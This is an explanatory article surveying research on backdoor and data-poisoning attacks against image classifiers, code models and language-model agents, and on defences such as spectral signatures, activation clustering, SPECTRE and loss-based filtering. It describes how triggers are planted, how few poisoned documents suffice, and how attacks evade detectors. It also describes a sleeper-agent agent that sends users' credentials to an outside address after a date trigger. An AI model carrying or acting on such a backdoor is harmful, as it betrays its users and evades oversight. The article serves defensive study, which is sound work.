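# Do deliberately planted backdoors look atypical enough to find and remove?

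## What is a planted backdoor, and in what ways could it look atypical?

In machine learning, a backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a pattern or phrase. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect. The usual method is data poisoning, which means slipping altered examples into the model's training data. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the first demonstrations in deep neural networks to 2017. Most early work concerned image classifiers, and the idea has since spread to language models and the software agents that run on them.

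Normal testing does not expose a backdoor, because the tester has no reason to supply the trigger. Many defences therefore assume that planting a backdoor also disturbs something else, and that a defender who looks in the right place will see it. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a disturbance and what the defender can inspect.

### A patch and a keyword

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, planted a backdoor in a small network that reads handwritten digits. They took 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, put a white patch in a corner of each, and changed the label to 7. The patch is the trigger, the altered pictures are the poisoned examples, and 7 is the target label, the answer the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present. The researchers then added the patch to new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 and measured the attack success rate, which is the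 share the network labelled 7.

At first the attack had a success rate of only 9.8%. The training set had no correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4, so the network could fit the false labels by treating those shapes as sevens, with little reliance on the patch. The researchers then added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch. Now only the patch distinguished the digits labelled 7 from the correctly labelled ones, and the success rate rose to 60.5%. The network still almost never called an unpatched digit a 7.

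Backdoors in language models work in much the same way. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) wrote documents that contain ordinary text, then an invented keyword, then random gibberish. A model trained on enough of them learns to produce gibberish after the keyword and normal prose everywhere else.

A trigger can also be a circumstance. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that does its work properly until the system date reaches 2026, and from then on also sends the user's credentials to an outside address. Researchers call this kind of language model a sleeper agent, meaning one trained to behave well until a trigger appears and badly afterwards.

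Backdoors are one of several kinds of poisoning. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes them from indiscriminate poisoning, which makes a model worse at everything, and from targeted poisoning, which makes it fail on particular untouched inputs. Guo and colleagues require a backdoored model to be about as accurate on clean inputs as a model without a backdoor, and the attack to have a high success rate. Training can meet both requirements because it minimises the sum of the model's errors on clean and poisoned examples. Learning a rule such as "patch means 7" reduces the error on poisoned examples without changing the error on clean ones.

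The false labels in the digit example can expose the attack, since anyone who looks at a patched 3 labeled 7 can see the mistake. In a clean-label attack, the attacker avoids this by keeping the correct label on every altered example and relying on the alteration alone to teach the model the trigger.

### Two kinds of attacker

Some attackers control only part of the training data. They might post pages on the public web and wait for an honest developer to collect them, or work for a contractor that supplies the developer with examples. The developer then trains the model. Other attackers train the model themselves and hand it over, or publish it for anyone to download. Both routes are a current concern. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post from Microsoft's security researchers, treats poisoned datasets and poisoned model files as two ways to hijack coding agents.

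*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models (2026)* explains that most research assumes an attacker who only supplies data will poison 5% of the training data or less, because a larger share could alert the model builder. A malicious builder doesn't face this limit and can poison as much of the data as they like. According to Guo and colleagues, such a builder can also write a special training objective that makes the backdoor easier to insert.

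Defenders' positions vary just as much. A developer with a suspect dataset has every poisoned example, mixed in with the rest of the data, and can watch the training from start to finish. Someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have the poisoned examples. They can feed the model inputs and read its outputs, compare its behaviour on their own clean data, and perhaps inspect its weights (the numbers set by training). They can't use several of the methods that work for the developer.

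### Where a backdoor might stand out

Atypicality is how far an example departs from the others on a stated measure. The measure has to be stated because an example can be extreme on one measure and ordinary on another. There are four broad places to measure it.

The raw input is the easiest place to look for something atypical, because a defender needs only the data to notice a page that collapses into random characters. The same check can run on inputs after the model is in use. But ordinary data is also full of strange things, so a filter for improbable words will raise false alarms, as Souly and colleagues point out. Simple outlier tests on raw images have done badly too. An attacker also doesn't have to use anything strange. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, used file paths containing a company's name as the trigger and stated the malicious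 rule in documents that read like routine technical notes.

A defender can look instead at the model's representation of an input, the list of numbers that encodes it at one of the network's inner layers. To a person, a patched 1 and a patched 3 look like a 1 and a 3 with a blemish. If a network has learned to classify both as 7s, it must encode the patch strongly enough to override the digits' shapes, and this may push the two images' representations close together and away from those of genuine 7s. This tendency of poisoned and clean examples to form distinct groups is called latent separation. Looking for it requires the suspect training examples, a model trained on them, and access to the model's inner layers. A user who has only downloaded the model doesn't have the training examples.

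A backdoor could also look atypical during training. The model's error on a poisoned example might fall unusually early or unusually late. A few examples might also have an outsized influence, so that leaving them out would change the model's behaviour a great deal. To measure these things, a defender must run the training or at least have detailed records of it, and some methods require training more than once. The overall error of a run is too coarse a signal. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four copies of an agent on the same mixture with different random seeds. The final errors were within 0.007 of each other, but the attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. It remains unclear whether tracking the error on each example would have revealed more.

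The last place a backdoor could look atypical is in the finished model. Its triggered behaviour is atypical, since few models without a backdoor answer a keyword with gibberish or upload passwords after a certain date. But the defender does not know the trigger, and without it the model usually behaves normally. Hu and colleagues found that their poisoned models with 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean one. A defender therefore has to provoke the behaviour by luck or search, catch it in use, or find its traces in the weights.

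For their credential-stealing agent, Pallakonda and colleagues sorted these options by the access each requires. Anyone who runs an agent can check its actions before they execute. Anyone with the weights can make the model's output more random than usual and watch for the bad behaviour to appear. Comparing the weights with those of an honest counterpart requires the original model and the recipe for training that counterpart, so a model hub could do it but most users couldn't.

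An attacker may know which defence they will face, and an attack designed with that knowledge is called adaptive. For instance, the attacker might choose poisoned data that scores as ordinary on the measure the defender plans to use.

### How few examples it takes

Until recently, researchers described the strength of a poisoning attack by the fraction of the training data it needed. If an attack's success depended on that fraction, very large models would be fairly safe, because an attacker would have to plant an enormous amount of text to make up even 0.1% of their training data.

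Souly and colleagues tested this by training language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 of their gibberish documents into each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. They scored the attack by giving each model 300 ordinary passages with and without the keyword and measuring the change in perplexity (how improbable the resulting text was). They took a rise of 50 as a sign of visible damage.

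One hundred documents were too few to plant the backdoor at any model size, but 250 were enough at every size, with rises above 200 by the end of training. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The amount of clean text made little difference.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a smaller dataset). They taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch into German when given a trigger. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for this to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the whole dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The number needed is "near-constant" only as dataset size changes. In another set of runs, changing the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) shifted it from 20 to 90.

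Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, cautioned that it covered simple, low-stakes behaviours. Later work supports that caution. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 fine-tuning runs and confirmed that the number of poisoned examples matters, rather than their share of the data. But their backdoor, a hidden action by an agent, needed far more poisoned examples. No run with fewer than 750 installed it, even when they made up 49% of the data, and installation became common only from about 1,000.

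In the most demanding check so far, Hu and colleagues poisoned only the initial training text, then put each model through clean post-training to turn it into a working agent. This included some safety training, which is meant to make a language model helpful, honest and harmless. The planted behaviour was to run a command from the attacker. They gave each model 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the command. With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0.0% at all three model sizes they tried, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With 2,500 documents and a rare string as the trigger, a single run at the largest size reached 1.4%. Poisoning 0.1% of the text, roughly half a million documents, raised the rate for the 4-billion-parameter models to 92.7% when the trigger was a file path and 10.5% when it was the rare string.

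These runs do not reproduce the consistent results across model sizes either. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rate was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. Each figure comes from one run, and runs in this setting vary widely, so these figures don't establish a trend. The figure of 250 documents seems to apply to one simple trick, measured before any post-training. Behaviours more useful to an attacker take more documents, though still a very small part of the data.

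Clean data can even help the attacker, as the digit example showed. Clarke and colleagues found the same in an 8-billion-parameter language model. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 number lists written by a copy of the model that had been told to reply only in German. Every request for a list mentioned the name Michael, and no list contained a German word. Training on these lists alone had no visible effect, but when the researchers mixed in 100,000 clean lists, the model replied in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. A defender who trains a test model on only a suspicious batch could therefore wrongly conclude that the batch is harmless.

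### What a good detector would find

Small numbers cause trouble for detection even when poisoned examples really are atypical. Imagine a detector that flags 95% of poisoned items (its true positive rate) and only 0.5% of clean ones (its false positive rate). Most people would call that an excellent detector. If a share p of the data is poisoned, then the share of flagged items that are really poisoned is

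0.95p / (0.95p + 0.005(1 − p)).

In an image dataset of 50,000 pictures, 150 of them poisoned, the detector would flag about 142 poisoned pictures and 249 clean ones. About a third of the flagged pictures would be poisoned, and a person could check all 391 in an afternoon. If the pictures fell into ten equal classes and the defender knew the target label, searching only that class would catch the same 142 poisoned pictures with about 24 false alarms.

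In a collection of 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, the same detector would flag about 238 poisoned documents and 500,000 clean ones, so about one flag in 2,100 would be correct. An attack could not be detected from the total number of flags, because a collection with no poison would also produce about 500,000, and chance alone would move that number by several hundred. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 2.4 in a million.

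The poison is the same in both cases, and a poisoned item is 190 times as likely as a clean one to set off the detector. That makes it highly atypical, but not necessarily findable. Whether a defender can find it also depends on how many clean items there are, what the defender can access, and how many false alarms they can check.

A defender who only wants to remove the poison can tolerate many false alarms. Deleting every flagged document would remove half a percent of the text collection and leave 12 or 13 poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. The attack would fail even if nobody discovered it. But an attacker who expects such a filter can plant 5,000 documents instead of 250, and about 250 will get through.

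## Do poisoned examples separate from clean ones inside the trained model?

Poisoned examples often separate from clean ones inside image classifiers, but a defender who looks only at the raw images is unlikely to see the separation. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, planted backdoors in face recognition systems and then tried to find the poisoned images with an ordinary outlier test. They averaged all the training images, measured each image's distance from the average, and discarded the 5% farthest away. This removed none of the poisoned images. Counting the images under each label didn't help either, because some people in the dataset already had far more photographs than others.

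Distance from the average image mostly reflects things like lighting, background and pose, and a pair of glasses blended faintly into a photograph changes that distance very little. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), by a different team, reports a similar result for handwritten digits. The team used an algorithm to sort the raw pictures under each label into two groups, hoping that one group would contain the poison. With 10% of each class poisoned, the sorting was right for 58.6% of the pictures, which is worse than calling every picture clean. When they instead sorted the trained network's representations of the same pictures, they were right for 99.97%.

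### Why training makes the trigger stand out

The separation arises because the trigger is so useful for predicting the label. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) tests attacks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. One attack puts a single grey pixel on pictures of planes and labels them as birds. The pixel is one of 1,024, so it hardly affects any measure of distance between pictures. But nothing else in a picture of a plane explains the label "bird", so training strengthens the network's response to the pixel. By the later layers, a tiny difference in the input has become a large difference in the representation.

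In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained traffic-sign classifiers on data in which 0.5% of the images carried a trigger and a false label. All of these images came from one class of sign, yet the trigger produced the false label on 54.6% of images across all classes. When the researchers put the trigger on random pictures that belonged to no class, the network gave 98.7% of them the same label. It had evidently learned to respond to the trigger regardless of what else was in the picture.

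Chen and colleagues suggest another reason for the separation. A stop sign with a sticker on it still looks like a stop sign, and the network must tell clean stop signs from speed limit signs. So it may represent the poisoned sign near the other stop signs and far from the speed limit signs whose label it shares.

Both explanations could be partly right, but they imply different results for clean-label attacks. In these attacks, the altered picture really belongs to the target class, so it has no features of another class to set it apart. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, found a clear separation in a clean-label attack too, which suggests that the trigger alone can cause it.

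### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues turned the idea into a detector, which works as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Group the training examples by label, and record the representation of each one at a late layer of the network.
3. Within each group, subtract the average representation from all the others, so that the group is centred on zero.
4. Find the direction in which the centred representations vary most. If they form the rows of a matrix, this direction is the matrix's top right singular vector, v.
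5. Give each example the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², where R(x) is its representation and R̄ is the group's average. This is its squared distance from the average along v.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, and retrain the network from scratch on the rest.

A small group of points far from the others stretches the cloud of data towards itself. If it stretches the cloud enough, v points roughly at the group, and the group's members get the highest scores. The researchers call this trace a spectral signature because it shows up in the spectrum (the set of singular values) of the data. Simpler measures were not enough to separate poisoned examples from clean ones. For example, the lengths of the two groups' representations overlapped heavily, as did their positions along a randomly chosen direction.

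The defender has to guess how many poisoned examples there could be. The method removes 1.5 times that many examples, to leave a margin for error. It does so in every class, because the defender doesn't know which label is the target.

### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method works. Let ε be the share of one class that is poisoned, and let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average representations of its clean and poisoned examples. Suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. The two groups are separable along v if

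‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

Clean and poisoned examples are "separable" if some cut-off score has less than a share ε of the clean examples above it and less than a share ε of the poisoned examples below it. This allows quite a few errors. In a class with 5% poison, almost half the examples above the cut-off could be clean.

With σ = 1 and ε = 5%, the squared distance must be at least 120, so the averages must be at least about 11 units apart. With ε = 0.1%, they must be at least about 77 units apart. The required distance grows because the poison adds ε(1 − ε)‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² to the variance along the line between the two averages, which shrinks as ε does. At 5% poison and a distance of 11, this is about 5.7, while natural variation contributes at most 1 in any direction. At 0.1% poison, the same distance adds only 0.12, so v will probably point along some natural variation instead. Poisoned examples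 are therefore harder to find when there are fewer of them, even if each one is just as unusual.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Its proof assumes almost nothing about the shape of the two groups, so it has to allow for very awkward ones, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant that would work. Their own data do not meet the condition. Assuming 500 poisoned images, the statistics they published for planes labelled as birds imply that the two averages were about 68 units apart, while the condition would require about 137. The method still removed nearly all of the poison in experiments of this kind.

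In their main tests, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class of 5,000, with a pixel or a small shape as the trigger. Wherever the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, the method left at most four poisoned images in the training data. After retraining, the trigger worked about as rarely as it did on a network trained only on clean images.

The method missed the most poisoned images in the weakest attack, 57 out of 250. That attack had a success rate of 74.2% before the method was applied. If the network has only partly learned the trigger, its representations contain less of it to detect. But the 57 remaining images were too few to plant the backdoor again, and the success rate after retraining was 2.0%.

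To test whether natural variety within a class could hide the poison, the researchers merged cats and dogs into a single class called "pets" and added poisoned cars to it. The method removed all the poisoned cars.

### Dividing each class in two

Activation clustering, introduced by Chen and colleagues, is a method for detecting a second group within a class, even if that group doesn't lie along the direction of greatest variation. For each class, the defender takes the representations at the last hidden layer and compresses them to about ten dimensions. The defender then uses k-means to divide them into two clusters, so that each point is close to the centre of its own cluster.

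K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender needs a way to tell whether the split indicates poisoning. One of the three methods Chen and colleagues tried was to compare the sizes of the clusters. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at most 70 to 30, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15.

Another check was the silhouette score, which is high when points lie close to their own cluster and far from the other one. Clean classes scored 0.11 or less and most poisoned classes scored more, but two poisoned classes scored 0.10 and 0.09. The most reliable check was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and then use it to classify the examples left out. The new network gave clean examples their original label and mostly assigned poisoned ones to the class they had come from.

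A defender can use these checks to decide that a class is clean and leave it alone, which the spectral method can't do. A person can also look at the examples in each cluster. In one test on traffic signs, the smaller cluster under "speed limit" was full of stop signs with a sticky note on them.

Activation clustering found essentially all the poison in handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. It also worked when the researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class. But these tests used a lot of poison, between 10% and 33% of the target class. Guo and colleagues report in their survey that the method separates the data poorly when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10 images.

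That seems to contradict Tran and colleagues, who detected single-pixel triggers on the same dataset. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) tested spectral signatures and clustering against the same attack, with 500 poisoned images in a class of 5,000. The attack's success rate was 94.2% without a defence. Spectral signatures reduced it to 0.4%, but clustering reduced it only to 82.0%, even though the researchers specified which of the two clusters to remove images from.

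So the poisoned examples were separated from the clean ones, but k-means did not detect it. This is a known weakness of k-means when one group is much smaller than the other. K-means is designed to minimize the total squared distance to the cluster centres, and splitting a large, spread-out class in half often reduces that total more than splitting off a small group at the side.

### Learning from the other classes

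Both methods examine each class on its own. Tang and colleagues showed how an attacker can exploit this. In their attack, the trigger works only on pictures from one chosen class. The attacker also adds a few pictures from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, so to fit the data, the network has to combine the trigger with the features of the chosen class.

On traffic signs, this attack succeeded on 97.0% of triggered pictures from the chosen class and only 12.1% of those from other classes. The poisoned and clean representations no longer separated in a two-dimensional plot, and the silhouette scores from activation clustering didn't distinguish the target class from the others.

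Their own detector, the Statistical Contamination Analyzer or SCAn, uses the other classes to learn what normal variation looks like. It treats each representation as the sum of two parts:

r = μ + e.

Here μ is the identity of the class, such as whose face it is, and e is a variation such as a smile or a change of lighting. SCAn assumes these variations follow the same distribution in every class. The defender estimates that distribution from a small set of examples known to be clean. A likelihood-ratio test then compares how well one identity and two identities fit the data in each class. If two fit much better, the class probably contains poison.

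This makes it possible to notice a gap that is small in absolute terms. Two groups of faces that are slightly apart in one direction are suspicious if faces hardly ever differ that way. A large gap may mean nothing if smiling moves every face a long way in the same direction.

SCAn needs some data that the defender can trust, and it assumes that examples vary in roughly the same ways in every class. Tang and colleagues designed it for tasks such as recognising faces and traffic signs, where this assumption is plausible. The assumption is less obviously true for classes as different as frogs and lorries.

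### Rescaling the representation

Hayase and colleagues also wanted to discount normal variation, but without a trusted set. They found that poisoned examples in real data often differ from clean ones in a direction where clean examples vary little. The direction of greatest variation can then reflect natural differences between clean examples, in which case the spectral method removes the wrong examples.

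Suppose the clean examples in a class have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and 2% of the class is poison lying 8 units away in the second direction. The poison raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 2.25. The variance in the first direction is 100, so the spectral method searches that direction and misses the poison. Dividing each direction by the standard deviation of the clean examples, a rescaling called whitening, changes the variances to 1 and about 2.25, so the second direction now stands out.

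The defender doesn't know which examples are clean, and so can't measure their variance directly. The variance of all the examples is 2.25 in the second direction, and dividing by that would erase the difference the defender is looking for. SPECTRE uses robust statistics, which are methods for estimating the mean and covariance of the majority when a minority of the data is corrupt. These methods need a great many examples in high dimensions, and a class of 5,000 pictures is too small for representations of 4,096 numbers. SPECTRE therefore first reduces the representations to a smaller number of dimensions, which it chooses automatically.

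After whitening, SPECTRE scores each example using every direction, but gives more weight to those with the greatest remaining variance. A score based only on the top direction misses poison that is spread over several directions, while one based on total distance from the centre picks up too much noise. The defender removes the highest scorers and retrains, as before. SPECTRE also uses the scores to identify the target class, so that examples are removed only from that class. It picked the right class in all the experiments where the attack succeeded more than a third of the time.

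Hayase and colleagues tested how much each step of SPECTRE contributes. With 125 poisoned images and a single-pixel trigger, the full method caught 124. It caught 51 when they whitened with the ordinary covariance of all the data, and none when they skipped whitening.

On the same attack, the spectral method raised the success rate from 62.7% with no defence to 83.4%. It removed clean pictures from the target class and left the poison in, so the poison made up a larger share of what remained. SPECTRE brought the success rate to zero but, like the spectral method, needs an estimate of the amount of poison.

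### Six ordinary attacks compared

Qi and colleagues ran all four detectors on six published attacks, which gives the fairest comparison. They put 150 poisoned images into CIFAR-10, about 0.3% of the dataset, and averaged the results over three runs. The first number in each table cell is the percentage of poisoned images that the detector removed, and the second is the attack success rate after retraining.

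| Attack | Success rate with no defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in the picture | 99.9 | 98.0 / 1.3 | 100.0 / 1.1 | 99.1 / 1.0 | 100.0 / 0.8 |
| Faint image over the whole picture | 89.0 | 53.8 / 58.6 | 0.0 / 87.8 | 0.0 / 87.8 | 96.4 / 5.7 |
| Trigger that varies with the picture ("Dynamic") | 97.5 | 87.8 / 72.4 | 30.6 / 69.7 | 62.9 / 46.3 | 99.8 / 7.7 |
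| Trigger that varies with the picture ("ISSBA") | 95.3 | 63.5 / 1.1 | 0.0 / 95.3 | 91.8 / 0.9 | 100.0 / 1.0 |
| Clean-label | 93.6 | 94.4 / 40.8 | 33.3 / 62.2 | 66.7 / 32.9 | 100.0 / 1.6 |
| Trigger that works on one class | 96.5 | 62.9 / 96.4 | 33.1 / 65.2 | 100.0 / 0.5 | 100.0 / 1.7 |

All the detectors found the simple patch, but they differed widely on the other attacks. SPECTRE removed 96% to 100% of the poison, spectral signatures removed 54% to 98%, and activation clustering removed anywhere from none to all of it. Since the poisoned dataset was the same kind each time, these gaps mostly reflect how well each method finds a separation that exists. Even the attack that Tang and colleagues designed to blend in left a separation that SCAn and SPECTRE could use.

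Several of the averages for activation clustering and SCAn are close to a third or two thirds, probably because the detector found nearly all the poisoned examples in some of the three runs and none in the others. If so, a defender who runs either detector once can't count on getting the average result.

Removing most of the poisoned examples did not always disable the backdoor. Spectral signatures removed 94.4% of them in the clean-label attack, and the backdoor still worked 40.8% of the time on average. In the "ISSBA" attack, the same method removed only 63.5%, and the backdoor almost stopped working. A backdoor survives if enough poisoned examples remain for the model to learn the trigger, and the number needed varies between attacks.

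The detectors also differ in how much clean data they discard. Spectral signatures discarded a little over 4% of the clean images (roughly 2,000) because it removes its quota of images from all ten classes. SPECTRE discarded about 0.2% (roughly 100). A developer with plenty of images could tolerate either loss, but only SPECTRE's list of removed images is short enough for someone to inspect and conclude that there had been an attack.

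On a dataset with no poison, spectral signatures discarded 15.0% of the images and SPECTRE discarded 1.5%, because both methods remove a preset number of images whether or not any are poisoned. Activation clustering and SCAn correctly discarded nothing, though they were worse at detecting poison in these tests.

The attackers in these results were not trying to defeat SPECTRE. Qi and colleagues also designed attacks to suppress the separation between poisoned and clean examples, and each of the four detectors removed at most a small part of that poison.

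### An early exception

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) had already shown that the separation isn't inevitable. In this attack, the poisoned pictures carry correct labels and don't contain the trigger. The attacker slightly alters a picture of the target class so that it looks the same to a person but has nearly the same representation as a picture of another class with the trigger on it. A network that learns to give the altered picture its correct label also learns to give that label to pictures with the trigger.

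The researchers applied the spectral signatures detector to ten pairs of image classes. In each pair, the target class held 800 clean pictures and 100 poisoned ones. They specified which class the detector should examine and allowed it to remove 135 pictures. It found no poisoned pictures in eight of the pairs, and 55 and 8 in the other two.

Removing 135 pictures at random would have caught about 15 poisoned ones. The detector did worse than that in nine of the ten pairs, so in those pairs the poisoned pictures were more typical than the clean ones on this measure. Saha and colleagues say the detector failed because the poisoned pictures were not separated from the rest of the target class.

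The way they trained the network probably contributed. In their main experiments, they started from a network already trained on clean data and retrained only its last layer. The earlier layers stayed fixed, so training could not amplify the trigger in the representation. When they retrained three layers in a related test, the attack became weaker but still worked. It isn't clear whether the detector would have done better there. But fine-tuning an existing network is common, so a defender can't assume that training has amplified the trigger.

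### Poisoned code

The same methods have been harder to use on programs than on pictures. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2026) studied models that read a Python function and write a one-sentence description of it. The poisoned functions contained harmless extra code or renamed variables as a trigger, and all had the same reassuring description. The study tested three kinds of trigger, each with 1%, 5% and 10% of the data poisoned. Without a defence, the attack succeeded every time in all nine scenarios.

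Earlier work on code had settled on a version of spectral signatures that uses the top ten directions instead of one. Le and colleagues compared it with other settings, 28 in all. In five of the nine scenarios, another setting reduced the attack's success rate further. With one kind of trigger at a 5% poisoning rate, the success rate was 100% under the usual settings, while the best settings reduced it to 4.3%. With the same trigger at a 10% poisoning rate, no setting brought it below 99%.

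The best number of directions depended on the amount of poison. At 1% poison, settings with ten or more directions left an average attack success rate of 10.8%, against 97.8% for settings with three or fewer. This fits the separability condition, since a small amount of poison adds too little variance to reach the top few directions. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions did slightly better, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

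A defender usually doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned, and Le and colleagues could identify the best settings only by retraining the model and testing it with the trigger. Their best results therefore show how separable the poisoned and clean examples are, not how well a defender would separate them in practice.

They also found that the share of poison removed poorly predicted whether the backdoor survived. Its correlation with the defence's success was 0.31 overall, and close to zero at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. The share of the remaining data that was clean was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.76, but a defender can't calculate either share without knowing which examples are poisoned.

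Most of these tests used CodeBERT and CodeT5, which are small by current standards. The researchers also tried a newer model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, at a 1% poisoning rate. Better settings halved the attack's success rate for two kinds of trigger, from 100% to 50% and from 25% to 12.5%. With the third kind, which always inserts the same piece of code, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. In the tests on images, this kind of fixed trigger had been the easiest to find.

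## Does a model learn poisoned examples differently from clean ones?

Spectral signatures and similar detectors examine a network after training. A developer who runs the training can also watch how the network learns, usually by tracking the loss. The loss is high when the network gives an example's label a low probability and close to zero when it predicts the label confidently. The developer can record every example's loss after each epoch, or full pass through the training data.

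### Poison that the network learns quickly

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, ran nine attacks on CIFAR-10, each poisoning 10% of the images, and plotted the average loss on the poisoned and clean images. In all nine, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones over the first few epochs. In six, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. This loss fell faster in the more successful attacks.

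A trigger is a simple feature that predicts the label almost perfectly, while recognising a frog or a plane means combining many weaker clues. Li, Koren and colleagues argue that an attacker can't easily avoid this difference, because a trigger that is hard to learn would work less often or need more poisoned examples.

Deleting the images with the lowest loss after a few epochs may not remove the backdoor, because the curves are averages and some poisoned images still have a high loss at that point. Some attacks need only 50 or 100 poisoned images, so a filter that misses a few can fail. If the developer waits longer, many clean images have a low loss too.

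Anti-Backdoor Learning therefore widens the gap before it uses it. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, it replaces the ordinary loss ℓ with

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ,

where γ is a threshold, set to 0.5. While an image's loss is above 0.5, training reduces it as usual. Once it drops below 0.5, training pushes it back up. Clean images end up hovering around the threshold, while the loss of many poisoned images falls so fast that it stays below. The method then isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss.

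For the other 80 epochs, the network trains normally on the remaining 99% of the images, but training now increases its loss on the isolated 1%. If those images are poisoned, their common feature is the trigger, so the network unlearns the link between the trigger and the target label. This can work even though 90% of the poisoned images are still in the training data. Deleting the isolated images and retraining from scratch worked less well. Even when the researchers isolated 20% of the data, a patch attack still succeeded 11.2% of the time.

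Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method reduced the average success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%, though the most resistant attack still succeeded 29.8% of the time. Accuracy on clean images was 84.8%, slightly higher than without the defence. In a harder test with half of the dataset poisoned, the method reduced the success rates of four attacks from 100% to between 5% and 27%.

### Poison that the network learns slowly

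Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *BackdoorBench* with different amounts of poison and trigger strengths. The network usually learned the poisoned images faster, especially when there were many of them or the trigger was strong. The exceptions were runs with a small patch as the trigger. In some of these, the loss fell more slowly on poisoned images than on clean ones, yet the finished network had a working backdoor.

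The researchers suspect the cause was data augmentation, the common practice of randomly cropping, flipping or otherwise altering training images, which can disrupt a small patch. Li, Koren and colleagues ran their attacks without augmentation because it weakens backdoors, which may be why they saw no such exceptions.

Wu and colleagues also looked at gradients, which measure how changing the network's weights would affect the loss on an example. Poisoned images had large gradients that pointed in similar directions, probably because they all train the network towards the same label. With many poisoned images, these gradients add up and the network learns the trigger quickly, but if only 0.1% of the data is poisoned, their combined effect is too weak to dominate training.

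Anti-Backdoor Learning can fail completely when the network learns the poisoned images too slowly. Wu and colleagues tested it against a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. When 10% of the data was poisoned, all 500 images it isolated were poisoned. At 5%, all 500 were clean, so the second stage made the network unlearn harmless images and left the backdoor in place. The success at 10% is also less impressive than it looks, because a clean-label attack poisons only images in the target class. That class is a tenth of CIFAR-10, so every image in it would carry the trigger.

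### Comparing whole loss curves

In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) plotted loss curves for seven attacks and found that the network learned some kinds of poisoned images faster than clean ones and others more slowly. When the trigger was a faint pattern of random noise, poisoned images were harder to learn than clean ones if there were few of them and easier if there were many. At some number in between, the average loss curve for poisoned images must come close to the curve for clean ones.

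Their defence, BaDLoss, looks for unusual curves of either kind. It requires 250 images that the defender knows to be clean, and works as follows:

1. Train a network for 30 epochs on all the data, including the 250 clean images, and record each image's loss at every epoch. This gives each image a list of up to 30 numbers.
2. For each image, find the 50 known clean images with the most similar lists, and calculate the average distance to them.
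3. Discard the 40% of images with the greatest average distance, and retrain from scratch on the rest.

BaDLoss is designed for datasets that contain several attacks at once, which its designers consider realistic for data collected from the web. In a test on CIFAR-10, seven attacks together poisoned about 8% of the images. The attacks' average success rate was 8.0% after BaDLoss, compared with an average of 64.5% across the other defences tested. On traffic signs, with six attacks, the figures were 10.3% and 84.3%.

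The results were more mixed with one attack at a time. On CIFAR-10, BaDLoss reduced the attacks' average success rate from 79.2% to 4.0%. Spectral signatures reduced it to 21.7%, and Anti-Backdoor Learning left it at 81.3%. Li, Koren and colleagues reported a very different result for Anti-Backdoor Learning, probably in part because their tests used more poison. Seven attacks that add up to 8% average just over 1% each, about a tenth of the amount in those earlier tests. On traffic signs, the average success rate was 32.7% after BaDLoss and 9.7% after a defence that searches the trained network for small triggers.

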